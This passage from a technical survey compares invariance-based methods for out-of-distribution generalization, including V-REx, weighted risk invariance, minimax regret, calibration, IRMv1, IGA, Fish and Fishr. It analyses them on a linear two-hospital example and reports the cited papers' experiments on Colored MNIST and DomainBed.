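V-REx is robust here to larger changes of the kind present in training. Its risk stays at 1 however much the unrecorded factors matter, and it does better than ERM once sY² exceeds 6. But someone who chose the penalty to stop relying on the laboratory gets a model that relies only on the laboratory reading. A moderate λ has a weaker version of the same effect. The weights are those of pair B with a and b exchanged, so at λ = 100 exposure has a weight of 0.11 and the laboratory reading 0.89.

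Now suppose there are three hospitals, where all the variances are 1 except that s2² is 4 at the second and sY² is 4 at the third. Equal risks at the first two require b = 0, and equal risks at the first and third require b = 1, so no linear predictor has equal risks at all three. The variance of the three risks is smallest at b = 0.5, which is also the ERM solution, so V-REx gives the same predictor as ERM for every λ.

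Krueger and colleagues ran experiments on Arjovsky and colleagues' variants of the linear example. The variants differ in which noise changes between environments, whether some common causes are hidden, and whether the inputs mix causes and effects together. They measured the mean squared error of the learned weights over seven trials, separately for causes and effects. When the noise in the effect varied, as in pair B, no error exceeded 0.008 for REx or 0.006 for IRM. The table shows the errors when the label noise varied instead and no causes were hidden.

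| Inputs | Weights on | IRM error | REx error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects separate | causes | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| Causes and effects separate | effects | 0.10 | 19.15 |
| Causes and effects mixed | causes | 0.039 | 7.76 |

In pair C the squared error of b would be 1. The reported figure of 19 may be much larger because the strength of the effect varies. If X2 = wY + N2, equal risks require b = 1/w, so a weak effect receives a large weight. At w = 0.23, for instance, the squared error is 19. IRM does better because the causal predictor still meets IRM's conditional-mean standard.

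*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also describes an unsuccessful fix, which subtracts the variance of Y in each environment from that environment's risk before comparing the risks. This lowered the error of 19.15 to 1.04, but the weights on the causes had errors of 0.77 to 0.94, even in the variants where plain REx had made almost none.

The linear example suggests why. The variance of Y is s1² + sY². Subtracting it works in pair C, where the causal predictor's risks of 1 and 4 both become −1. In pair A, only exposure varies, and the subtraction turns ERM's equal risks of 0.5 into −1.5 and −4.5. To equalize the adjusted risks, V-REx would have to move to a predictor with risks of 1.5 and 4.5. The right quantity to subtract is sY² alone, but estimating it requires knowing which inputs are the causes.

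V-REx can do better than IRM even when noise is uneven. It did so on control tasks where randomness in the simulation and in the agent's behaviour produced both uneven noise and covariate shift. Krueger and colleagues think the benefit of handling the covariate shift outweighed the harm from the noise.

### Noise that differs between inputs

Label noise that depends on the input is harmless if every environment has the same mix of inputs, but under invariant covariate shift some environments contain more of the inputs with noisy labels.

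Suppose that records are of two kinds. Easy records have the wrong label 5% of the time and hard records 30% of the time. At one hospital 80% of the records are easy, and at another only 20% are. A predictor that always gives the true diagnosis disagrees with the recorded label at these rates:

- first hospital: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%
- second hospital: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

No predictor based on the invariant features can do better at either hospital. Suppose each record also has a billing department stamp, which differs from the label 12% of the time at the first hospital and 16% at the second, for both kinds of record. Predicting from the stamp gives a lower average error than predicting from the diagnosis (14% against 17.5%) and a smaller gap between the hospitals (4 points against 15). V-REx therefore selects the stamp at every λ, even though only the stamp's relation to the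 label changes between hospitals.

The linear example shows the same failure if the label noise grows with exposure. Keep the two hospitals of pair A, but let NY have variance x² for a patient with exposure x. Its average variance at a hospital is then s1², and the risk becomes

[(a+b−1)² + (b−1)²]s1² + b²s2².

Because s1² rises from 1 to 4, the risks are equal only if both squares are zero, which again means a = 0 and b = 1. Yet the relation between severity and the two inputs is identical at both hospitals, so this is pure covariate shift. In a Gaussian example with two features from Wong and colleagues, any predictor with equal risks would likewise have to discard the causal feature completely. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty treats errors from noisy data the same as errors from a model that has not yet learned something, so it can force equally bad predictions everywhere.

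### Weighting each input by its density elsewhere

The method of Wong and colleagues, weighted risk invariance (WRI), compares the two hospitals as if they had the same mix of invariant features. To compare environment i with environment j, it multiplies the loss on each record from i by the density that the record's invariant features have in j:

R_ij = E_i[ p_j(X_inv) × loss ].

In the example with easy and hard records, the weighted risks of the correct predictor are:

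- first hospital: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.056
- second hospital: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.056

Each kind of record now has the same total weight, 0.16, at both hospitals. The stamp has weighted risks of 0.038 and 0.051, so the penalty now counts against the stamp. The full objective is

Σ R_e + λ Σ (R_ij − R_ji)²,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different environments. If every weight is the same constant, the penalty reduces to that of V-REx. The weighted differences can be very small. In this example, the correct predictor has a lower objective than the stamp only if λ is above about 210.

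Proposition 1 of the paper shows that the weighted risks are equal for any predictor that uses only the invariant features, provided the weights α in environment i and β in environment j depend only on those features and satisfy α·p_i(X_inv) = β·p_j(X_inv). The predictor's loss doesn't depend on the spurious features, so they integrate out of the weighted risk. This leaves the loss averaged over α·p_i(X_inv) and P(Y|X_inv) in environment i. The first equals β·p_j(X_inv) and the second is the same in both environments, so environment j gives the same average. The noise can depend on the input in any way, as long as P(Y|X_inv) is the same in every environment.

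The proposition shows only that good predictors pass the test; bad ones might pass too, and they all do if the weights are zero. Theorem 1 rules this out for linear regression with squared error, where the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise of constant variance, and each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise. If there are more environments than spurious features, and the environments are in "general position", a linear model with equal weighted risks must have a coefficient of zero on every spurious feature.

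To prove this, Wong and colleagues expand the squared error. The matched weights make all terms involving only the invariant features and the label equal in the two environments, so these terms cancel. Each pair of environments then leaves one equation, and setting the coefficients of the spurious features to zero solves all of them. General position means that the environments differ enough to rule out any other solution. When the weights are ratios of densities, this condition holds with probability 1. For other weights, including the densities that the method uses, that is a conjecture. The theorem also assumes constant noise, although the method's main advantage over V-REx is that it handles input-dependent noise.

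Applied to the linear example, with the density of X1 known and λ very large, the weighted penalty gives the following weights (a, b).

| Pair | V-REx | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A, with noise that grows with exposure | 0, 1 | 0.29, 0.71 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| D | 1, 1/6 or 2/3, 1/6 | 1, 0 |

In both versions of pair A, the weighted risks are equal for every predictor, so the result is the ERM solution. In pair D, weighting makes the spread of exposure the same at both hospitals, so the spread can no longer offset the difference in laboratory error, and only b = 0 equalizes the risks. The method does not help in pair C, because exposure has the same distribution at both hospitals. The weights are therefore the same too, and the causal predictor's weighted risk is still four times as large at the second hospital.

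Density ratios are the more familiar choice of weight. With the first hospital as the reference, each easy record from the second would count 0.8/0.2 = 4 times and each hard one 0.25 times. But if only 1% of the second hospital's records were easy, each would count 80 times, and a few records would determine the result. Ratios also fail for inputs that one environment lacks entirely. Weighting by densities instead drops such inputs from the penalty, so only the ERM term applies to them.

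### Learning the weights

The weights depend on the invariant features, and anyone who already knew those features would not need the penalty. Weighting by the density of all the inputs does not work in general, because matching their full distribution can make an invariant model look non-invariant. But Wong and colleagues found that it worked in a Gaussian example with one invariant and one spurious feature. With the exact joint densities of the two features, training drove the model's coefficient on the spurious feature to zero, even when the model began by using only that feature.

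For harder data they train a predictor together with one density model per environment, which estimates how common each learned representation is there. They alternate between two steps:

1. Keep the density models fixed and train the predictor on the objective above.
2. Keep the predictor fixed and update the density models, using the same loss.

Density models that output zero everywhere would make the penalty vanish, so the loss has a third term, the negative logarithm of the estimated density, which discourages low estimates. The estimates are also forced into a preset range, because the size of the penalty otherwise varied so much that λ was difficult to choose.

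The paper gives no guarantee that the alternation converges to an invariant predictor. In the Gaussian example, the learned densities were close to the true densities where the environments overlapped and less reliable elsewhere. Errors outside the overlap have little effect on the penalty because at least one of the two densities is small there.

### Experiments with uneven noise

To test the method on images, Wong and colleagues changed the label noise in Colored MNIST so that the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 are mislabeled 5% of the time and the others 25%. A second version adds invariant covariate shift by placing 65% of the images of the four cleaner digits in the first training environment, 5% in the second and 30% in the test environment. If all ten digits are equally common, a classifier that recognizes every digit is wrong on about 9% of the first environment and 24% of the second, much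 like the correct predictor for the two hospitals above.

They first replaced each image with two numbers, the digit and its colour, and computed both penalties for a predictor that uses only the digit and for one that uses only the colour. The table gives the penalties multiplied by 1,000.

| Penalty | Digit, no shift | Colour, no shift | Digit, with shift | Colour, with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
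| V-REx | 0.0 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Weighted | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

With covariate shift, the V-REx penalty is lower for colour than for the digit, so a larger λ pushes the model towards colour, the wrong feature. The weighted penalty is still zero for the digit, but for colour it falls by more than 80%.

Training on the images gave these test accuracies, in percent, averaged over five runs:

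| Method | Uneven noise | Uneven noise and covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| Weighted | 75.1 | 74.7 |

Adding covariate shift lowers V-REx's accuracy by 9 points and barely changes the weighted method's, as the theory predicts. But the weighted method already leads V-REx by 8 points without the shift, where both penalties are zero for a predictor that uses only the digit. The theory doesn't explain this 8-point lead. The authors also chose every model by its accuracy on validation data from the test environment. They argue that this better shows what a method can do under shift, but someone training a model for a hospital they have no data from couldn't choose models this way.

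IRM loses 6 points, and Wong and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to sample size. They say IRM would find the invariant predictor with unlimited data. But its practical form averages a gradient over the whole environment, so a violation confined to a few inputs barely changes the average. In an experiment with two features and a large invariant covariate shift, ERM, IRM and V-REx kept selecting classifiers that used the spurious feature as the sample grew, while the weighted method soon stopped. No amount of additional data would have helped V-REx.

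The support is weaker in a larger simulation with ten invariant and ten spurious features, five classes and four training environments. When the invariant features had the same mean in every environment, the weighted method scored 55.9% and V-REx 52.5%. The weighted method's lead shrank as the means moved apart, although this is where it should have gained most. At the largest distance, V-REx scored 56.8% and the weighted method 56.1%, a difference well within the reported uncertainties.

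On five real image datasets from DomainBed, the weighted method averages 62.5%, close to ERM at 62.0%, V-REx at 61.0% and IRM at 60.1%. All methods started from features extracted by an ERM-trained network. V-REx and IRM trail mainly because of one dataset, DomainNet, where they score 26.6% and 22.7% and ERM scores 33.5%. Two methods with no causal motivation do as well as the weighted one. CORAL, which aligns the feature statistics of the environments, averages 62.5%, and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, averages 62.6%.

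The density models can also be used to flag inputs that are unlike the training data. In a test on mirrored digits, which should look unfamiliar, a randomly chosen mirrored digit received a lower density than a normal one about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the IRM model's confidence gave 57%.

### Regret and calibration

Another way to allow for hard environments is to take a model's risk in each environment and subtract the lowest risk that any available model could achieve there. The difference is the model's *regret*. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimizing the largest regret instead of the largest risk.

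They give an example with two sources of numbers. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of the mean, under squared error.

| Estimate | Risks | Regrets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04, 0.29 | 0, 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.21, 0 |

The estimate of 0.3 is closer to the two means overall. Minimizing the largest risk still selects 0.6, because the second source's noise makes its risk the larger of the two. A strong penalty on unequal risks would also select 0.6. Minimizing the largest regret selects 0.3.

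Regret can also be misleading. In another of their examples, model A has risks of 0.5 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, while model B has risks of slightly over 0.5 in environment 1 and 0.4 in environment 2. A third model has zero risk in environment 1, so the regrets of A and B there are 0.5 and slightly over 0.5. Minimax regret therefore selects A, although B is far better in environment 2 and barely worse in environment 1.

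For the shifts considered here, the main limitation is that a model can have low regret and still use spurious features. In pair C, the best weight on the laboratory reading is 0.5 at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second, and minimax regret gives 0.68. In pair B it gives 0.32, and the risk at s2² = 100 is then 10.5, worse than ERM's 8.7. Agarwal and Zhang prove their guarantee for a known family of reweightings of the training data, so it does not extend to laboratories much worse than any in training.

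Calibration matches the goal of finding invariant features more closely. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, events to which it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) require this in each environment separately. If, among patients given a 90% probability of illness, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier probably relies on something that changes between the hospitals.

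This requirement does not penalize hard cases. The correct predictor can assign 95% confidence to its answers on the easy records above and 70% on the hard ones. Both figures are right at both hospitals, although the error rates are 10% and 25%. A predictor that uses the stamp would need 88% confidence at the first hospital and 84% at the second, so no single figure is right at both.

Wald and colleagues prove that a binary classifier calibrated in every training environment is also invariant, meaning that a given output implies the same chance of the event in each environment. Conversely, any invariant classifier can be calibrated by relabelling its outputs, without increasing squared error. For linear regression with Gaussian data, they allow covariate shift in the causal features and show that, under mild conditions, a model calibrated in every training environment puts the correct weights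 on the causes and zero weight on the spurious effects. The number of environments must exceed both the number of spurious features and the number of causal features plus two.

Calibration alone is not enough, because if the event is equally common in every environment, a model that always outputs that frequency is calibrated but useless. Training must therefore also reward accuracy. Wald and colleagues suggest three ways to use the idea: choosing among trained models by their calibration across environments, adjusting the outputs of a finished model, and adding a calibration penalty during training. They report better accuracy on unseen environments for Colored MNIST and four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark built from real distribution shifts.

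Their theory assumes that the environment never affects the label directly, which excludes pair C. For regression, they require a model to predict the label's variance as well as its mean. In pair C, the label's variance given exposure differs between the hospitals, so the causal predictor fails this version of the test too.

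## Penalties on gradient means and gradient variances

In pair C, the causal predictor is right on average at both hospitals, but its risks are 1 and 4, so V-REx rejects it. A penalty on gradients can avoid this mistake if it uses the average gradient in each environment, but not if it uses the variance of the gradients.

In training, every record has its own gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss on that record changes with each parameter. Take a linear model with squared error, and write f for its prediction. The gradient for the coefficient of a feature z is

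2(f − Y)z.

Suppose the model predicts the conditional mean, f = E[Y|z]. Among records with the same z, the errors average to zero, so the gradients do too. This is true at every value of z, so if E[Y|z] is the same in every environment, the mean gradient is zero in all of them, even if P(z) and the noise level differ.

The variance of the gradients behaves differently. For the same model it equals

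4E[Var(Y|z) × z²],

which is label noise times the squared feature, averaged over the environment's inputs. It changes when the noise changes, and also when the distribution of z changes. In the linear example with X1 as the only feature, the variance at the causal predictor is 4·s1²·sY². Without the factor of 4, that is 1 at both hospitals in pair B, but 1 at the first and 4 at the second in pairs A, C and D.

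### Three penalties on mean gradients

To turn IRM's requirement of a single best classifier into a penalty, Arjovsky and colleagues shrink the classifier to a single number w that multiplies the model's output f. They fix w at 1, which loses nothing, because the model can absorb any other value into f. For squared error and cross-entropy, the risk is a convex function of w, so w = 1 is the best multiplier exactly when the derivative there is zero. IRMv1 therefore minimizes

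average risk + λ × average of (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²,

where the second average runs over the environments. For squared error the derivative is 2E_e[f(f − Y)]. The method assumes that some features have the same E[Y|features] everywhere, and it makes no assumption about how often their values occur. The penalty can also be zero for a model that violates this condition, if errors at some inputs offset errors at others.

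Koyama and Yamaguchi proposed inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA) in *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020). They look for the predictor that carries the most information about the label among those whose relation to the label is invariant. As *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) writes it, the objective is

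sum of risks + λ × trace Var(∇R_1, …, ∇R_m).

The trace sums the variance of each parameter's mean gradient across environments. IGA thus requires the mean gradients to be equal, whereas IRMv1 requires its one derivative to be zero.

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, describe IGA and a related method called Fish, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2021, as searches for minima of the loss that all environments share. Fish rewards a large inner product between mean gradients. For two environments with mean gradients g_1 and g_2, one can write its goal as minimizing

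average risk − λ × (g_1 · g_2).

The inner product grows with the length of the gradients as well as with their agreement in direction. In pair B, the ERM solution has gradients of equal size and opposite sign, with an inner product of −0.73, while the causal predictor has an inner product of 4. A small λ therefore moves the solution toward the causal predictor. But above a λ of about 0.06, the objective falls without limit, because predictors far from any good solution have long gradients that roughly agree. IGA avoids this problem because it penalizes the squared difference between the gradients.

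### The four pairs under IRMv1 and IGA

In the linear example, the IRMv1 penalty is zero at a hospital if

(a+b)(a+b−1)s1² + b(b−1)sY² + b²s2² = 0.

IGA compares two mean gradients, one for each coefficient:

- for a: 2(a+b−1)s1²
- for b: 2[(a+b−1)s1² + (b−1)sY² + b·s2²]

The table gives the predictor with the lowest average risk among those with zero penalty, which is the limit for large λ.

| Pair | IRMv1 (a, b) | IRMv1 risks | IGA (a, b) | IGA risks |
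|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 4 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| D | 0.86, 0.17 | 0.81, 0.73 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In pair A, which has pure covariate shift, both methods keep the ERM solution, as V-REx does. That solution predicts E[Y|X1,X2], which is the same at both hospitals, so every mean gradient is zero. In pair B, subtracting one hospital's IRMv1 condition from the other's leaves 3b² = 0, so b must be zero. The remaining candidates are the causal predictor and a model that always predicts zero, which has twice the risk.

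The two methods choose different predictors in pair C. For IRMv1, the difference between the two hospitals' conditions is 3b(b−1), so b must be 0 or 1. If b = 1, the condition at the first hospital becomes a² + a + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. IRMv1 therefore chooses the causal predictor, with b = 0, even though its risks are unequal. IGA, like V-REx, gives all the weight to the laboratory reading. At the causal predictor, the mean gradient for b is −2 at the first hospital and −8 at the second. Giving the reading a small positive weight would lower the risk at both hospitals, with a faster drop at the second, where the reading is more informative. The argument that mean gradients vanish covers only the features a model uses, but IGA here also includes the gradient for the reading, which the causal predictor ignores. The penalty on the causal predictor would be zero if a network's earlier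 layers had discarded the reading and IGA compared gradients only in the last layer.

IRMv1 fails in pair D. Subtracting one condition from the other gives (a+b)(a+b−1) = b², and substituting this back gives 6b² = b, so b is either 0 or 1/6. The solution with b = 1/6 has a ≈ 0.86 and an average risk of 0.77, below the causal predictor's 1, but its risk is 3.5 at a new hospital where s2² = 100. This predictor satisfies the conditions at both hospitals because the greater variety in exposure offsets the better laboratory. Since all the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, E[Y|f] = f also holds at both hospitals. The predictor therefore meets the exact IRM requirement as well as the approximate one, so the fault lies in the invariance requirement itself.

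The V-REx penalty is positive for this solution because the risks, 0.81 and 0.73, differ. The IRMv1 penalty is positive for both of the non-causal solutions that have zero V-REx penalty in pair D, so only the causal predictor makes both penalties zero there. Using both penalties does not always work, though, because in pair C one requires b = 1 and the other requires b = 0. With a third hospital whose variances all equal 1, IRMv1 alone would also identify the causal predictor in pair D, since comparing that hospital with the first gives 3b² = 0.

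### ERM and IRM with limited data

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, asked how many records each method needs. They let the learner choose from a finite set of |H| models and require it to come within ν of the lowest risk with probability 1 − δ. L is an upper bound on the loss, L′ an upper bound on its derivative with respect to the multiplier w, and ε the amount by which the gradient penalty may exceed zero. Under covariate shift, if the set contains the true E[Y|X] and every input can occur in every environment, the following numbers of records suffice:

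- ERM: (8L²/ν²) log(2|H|/δ)
- IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ)

The last expression does not depend on |H|, so for a large set of models the first expression for IRM determines how many records IRM needs. With a million models and δ = 0.05, IRM needs 4% more records than ERM. Both methods converge to the same predictor.

Their other main result covers inputs that include an effect of the label, such as X2, or a variable that shares a hidden cause with the label. On these inputs, ERM stays biased however much data it has. IRM comes within a distance √ε of the correct coefficients with (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2|H|/δ) records, so halving the distance takes sixteen times as many. For n inputs and a label that depends on its causes through a polynomial of degree p, the number of environments must grow like n^p. The result also assumes the same noise variance in every environment,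 which excludes pair C. Ahuja and colleagues corrected an error in the proof for the linear case after two readers reported it, and say that the main findings did not change.

To test the theory, they made four versions of Colored MNIST. In the first, the digit determines the label without noise and colour is assigned at random, but images are then sampled according to whether their colour agrees with the label. Colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of images in the two training environments and in 10% in the test environment, while P(Y|X) stays fixed, so the shift is pure covariate shift. The anticausal version is the original dataset, in which the label determines the colour. In the confounded version, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped, and the hybrid version combines the anticausal and confounded mechanisms. The table gives test errors in percent, averaged over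 ten runs.

| Version | Method | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | 47.3 | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| Covariate shift | IRM | 42.8 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| Anticausal | ERM | 78.0 | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| Anticausal | IRM | 77.1 | 60.4 | 32.8 |
| Confounded | ERM | 65.2 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| Confounded | IRM | 65.6 | 59.3 | 44.9 |
| Hybrid | ERM | 65.4 | 62.1 | 59.7 |
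| Hybrid | IRM | 67.0 | 51.5 | 32.8 |

As the theory predicts, neither ERM nor IRM is better at every sample size under covariate shift. With 1,000 images, covariate shift still makes ERM wrong almost half the time, even though P(Y|X) never changes. More data fixes this. In the other three versions, more data barely helps ERM, and IRM does better than ERM only from 10,000 images. Even with 60,000 images, IRM's error on the confounded version is 45%, little better than guessing.

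Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight using held-out data from the training environments, on which models that use colour usually score better. But the four weights they tried were all between 10,000 and 100,000, so they could not have chosen zero. Someone who used the same data to choose between a large weight and zero might well choose zero, which is ERM.

They also ran a regression version with ten inputs. Its training environments differ in both the spread of the causes and the label noise, so it combines pairs A and C. With no effects or hidden causes, the squared error of the coefficients at 2,000 records was 0.018 for ERM and 0.035 for IRM. With hidden causes, IRM had the lower error at 50 records (0.59, against 1.48 for ERM), but at 2,000 records both had an error of 0.07, because ERM's permanent bias happened to be small.

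### How nonlinear IRM can revert to ERM

The guarantee for IRM depends on restricting the model to linear or polynomial functions. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how IRM can fail without this restriction. In the paper's data model, a label of +1 or −1 comes with two groups of Gaussian features. The invariant features have the same mean and variance given the label in every environment. The d_e spurious features have a mean μ_e that depends on the environment. The learner observes only some function of all the features, but can in principle recover the features from it.

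If this function and the model are linear and there are more than d_e training environments, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. In the same linear setting with d_e environments or fewer, some combination of spurious features has the same best weight in every training environment, and a predictor that adds this combination satisfies IRM at a lower risk. Pair D has two environments and one spurious feature, so it has enough environments, but the distribution of its invariant feature also changes between them, which the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues does not allow.

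For nonlinear models no such count helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor in these steps:

1. Draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of spurious features seen in training. In high dimensions, nearly all points of a Gaussian cluster lie at about the same distance from its centre, so a ball slightly larger than that distance contains nearly all the training data.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
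3. Outside the balls, use all the features with the weights that ERM would choose.

This predictor matches the ideal one on nearly all training data, so its gradient penalty is almost zero. Suppose there are 1,000 spurious features of variance 1, so that points lie about 32 from their cluster's centre, and the balls around the centres have radius 39. Then at most about 3 in 10¹⁴ of the training data lies outside the balls, and no realistic sample would contain such a record. The ERM weights lower the risk on the few records outside, so the IRM objective may even be lower for this predictor than for the ideal one. But if a new environment's cluster lies far enough from all the training clusters, nearly all its records fall outside the balls and receive the ERM prediction. If the spurious correlations there are also reversed and strong enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97% of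 records.

The linear example shows this on a small scale. In pair B, suppose a nonlinear model uses X1 alone when the laboratory reading is between −12 and 12, and the ERM weights otherwise. Fewer than one training patient in a million has a reading outside that range, so the risk and every penalty are almost the same as for a model that always uses X1 alone. At a hospital where s2² = 100, 23% of patients have a reading outside the range, and the reading is most misleading for these patients. With many independent readings instead of one, almost every patient there would have at least one outside the range.

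Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to alternatives such as V-REx, since any penalty computed on the training data does not depend on what a model does elsewhere. They conclude that in the nonlinear case these methods do not improve on ERM. They prove that a bad solution with a nearly ideal objective exists, but the theorem does not establish whether gradient descent on a neural network finds such a solution. IRM's success on Colored MNIST does not contradict them, because both colours occur with every digit in training and only the proportions change in the test images.

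### Fishr and the variance of gradients

Fishr replaces mean gradients with their spread. For each environment, Ramé and colleagues compute the variance of the per-example gradients separately for every parameter, which gives a vector v_e. They then minimize

average risk + λ × average of ‖v_e − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the mean of the vectors over environments. They object that averaging the gradients, as IGA and Fish do, throws away the disagreements between individual records.

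Their theoretical argument concerns the shape of the loss around a solution. A solution is inconsistent if some change of parameters leaves the risk in one environment almost the same but raises it sharply in another. They show that, near a minimum the environments share, this inconsistency consists of the difference between the risks and the difference between the curvatures (second derivatives) of the loss. Since the variance of the gradients approximates the curvature under certain conditions, they argue that matching the variances across environments reduces both differences.

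For linear regression, however, the second derivative with respect to the coefficient of z is 2E[z²], which depends only on the inputs. In pair A, the curvature for exposure is 2 at the first hospital and 8 at the second for every predictor. Requiring equal curvature would therefore rule out invariant covariate shift in exposure. In pair C, the curvature for exposure is the same at both hospitals, but the gradient variances at the causal predictor are 1 and 4, so curvature is a poor proxy for gradient variance. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation holds only under strong assumptions, including that the model's predicted probabilities approach the true P(Y|X).

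They also describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features. For a classifier's constant term, the per-example gradient is the error itself, so Fishr compares mean squared errors. For the weight on feature z, it compares the mean of the squared errors multiplied by z². If z is 1 for smokers and 0 for others, they say, Fishr matches risks among smokers. More exactly, it matches the share of smokers times their risk. Suppose the mean squared error among smokers is 0.2 at both hospitals, but 80% of one hospital's patients smoke and 20% of the other's. Fishr then compares 0.16 with 0.04 and penalizes the model, even though its error among smokers is the same at both hospitals.

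A penalty that cannot reach zero is harmful only if a worse model makes it smaller. The next table gives the predictors that minimize the Fishr penalty in the linear example when the model has both inputs and a constant term. The last two columns give the risk at a new hospital where s2² = 100 and the other variances are 1.

| Pair | Fishr (a, b) | ERM (a, b) | Fishr risk at s2² = 100 | ERM risk at s2² = 100 |
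|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| B | 0.72, 0.14 | 0.71, 0.29 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| C | 0.28, 0.86 | 0.29, 0.71 | 74 | 51 |
| D | 0.72, 0.24 | 0.71, 0.29 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

The penalty is above zero in all four pairs. In pair A, covariate shift keeps the penalty above zero for any choice of weights, but the penalty is smallest at the ERM solution, so the solution does not move. In pair C, Fishr pushes the model towards the laboratory reading, as V-REx does, though not all the way. In pair B, Fishr only halves the weight on the reading, because the gradient for the reading's coefficient varies more at the second hospital even when that coefficient is zero. A network that learns its own features could avoid this by discarding X2 before the last layer, because the causal predictor has zero penalty when X1 is the only remaining feature.

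When features are learned, the penalty can also be reduced without changing any predictions. Halving a feature and doubling its weight divides the gradient variance for that weight by 4, and its part of the penalty by 16. IRMv1 does not have this weakness, because it fixes the multiplier at 1.

### Fishr's experiments

Ramé and colleagues ran Fishr on Colored MNIST with the settings Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM. They applied the penalty to all the network's weights, to the last layer (the classifier) alone, or to the earlier layers alone. They also tested each model on grey digits and repeated the experiment without the 25% of wrong labels. The table gives accuracies in percent.

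| Method | Training | Test | Grey test | Test, no wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 91.8 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 95.3 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 93.6 |
| Fishr, classifier | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 95.3 |
| Fishr, earlier layers | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 93.5 |

Fishr beats V-REx and IRM on the standard test. Applying it to all weights also cut the squared difference between the two training risks from 0.01 with ERM to about 0.000004, which supports the claim that matching gradient variances brings the risks together. The highest test accuracy, 73.8%, is less impressive than it looks because that model does better on the test images than on the training images or on grey digits, which suggests that it partly predicts the opposite of what colour indicated in training.

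This dataset suits Fishr because, as in pair B, only the spurious relation changes. The mix of digits and the label noise are the same in both training environments, so a model that uses only shape has equal gradient variances in both.

The version without wrong labels is more informative. The digit determines the label, so P(Y|X) is the same in every environment and the shift is pure covariate shift, as in the first version of Ahuja and colleagues. Fishr on the classifier beats ERM by 3.5 points, and V-REx does equally well. This fits the formula for the gradient variance, which is zero at the correct predictor when there is no label noise, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The result shows that Fishr can help under covariate shift when labels are clean and data are limited, but it leaves open what happens when labels are noisy and the mix of invariant features changes.

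Shi and colleagues designed a small synthetic dataset with one invariant feature and three non-invariant ones. ERM reached 57% accuracy on the test environment, while Fish and Fishr both reached 93%. Fishr still gave two of the non-invariant features a weight of 1.2 each, compared with 2.0 for the invariant feature.

Ramé and colleagues make a broader claim from DomainBed. They say that Fishr is the only method that efficiently handles both "correlation shift", in which a feature's relation to the label changes, and "diversity shift", in which new environments bring new kinds of inputs, such as drawings after photographs. These correspond roughly to concept shift and covariate shift. Their main comparison chooses settings by accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. Some of the results, in percent:

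| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 63.0 | 50.5 | 28.0 |
| V-REx | 67.0 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 65.7 | 51.4 | 30.1 |
| Fish | 61.8 | 77.8 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 50.8 | 43.4 |
| CORAL | 58.6 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 52.8 | 41.8 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 78.2 | 86.9 | 68.2 | 53.6 | 41.8 |

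Fishr is the only one of these methods that beats ERM in every column. Over all seven datasets (the seventh contains rotated digits, on which all methods score about 98%), Fishr averages 70.8% and ERM 68.7%. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the averages are 71.1% for Fishr, 71.0% for CORAL and 70.5% for ERM, so on the other datasets Fishr does about as well as CORAL, which aligns feature statistics and ignores the labels.

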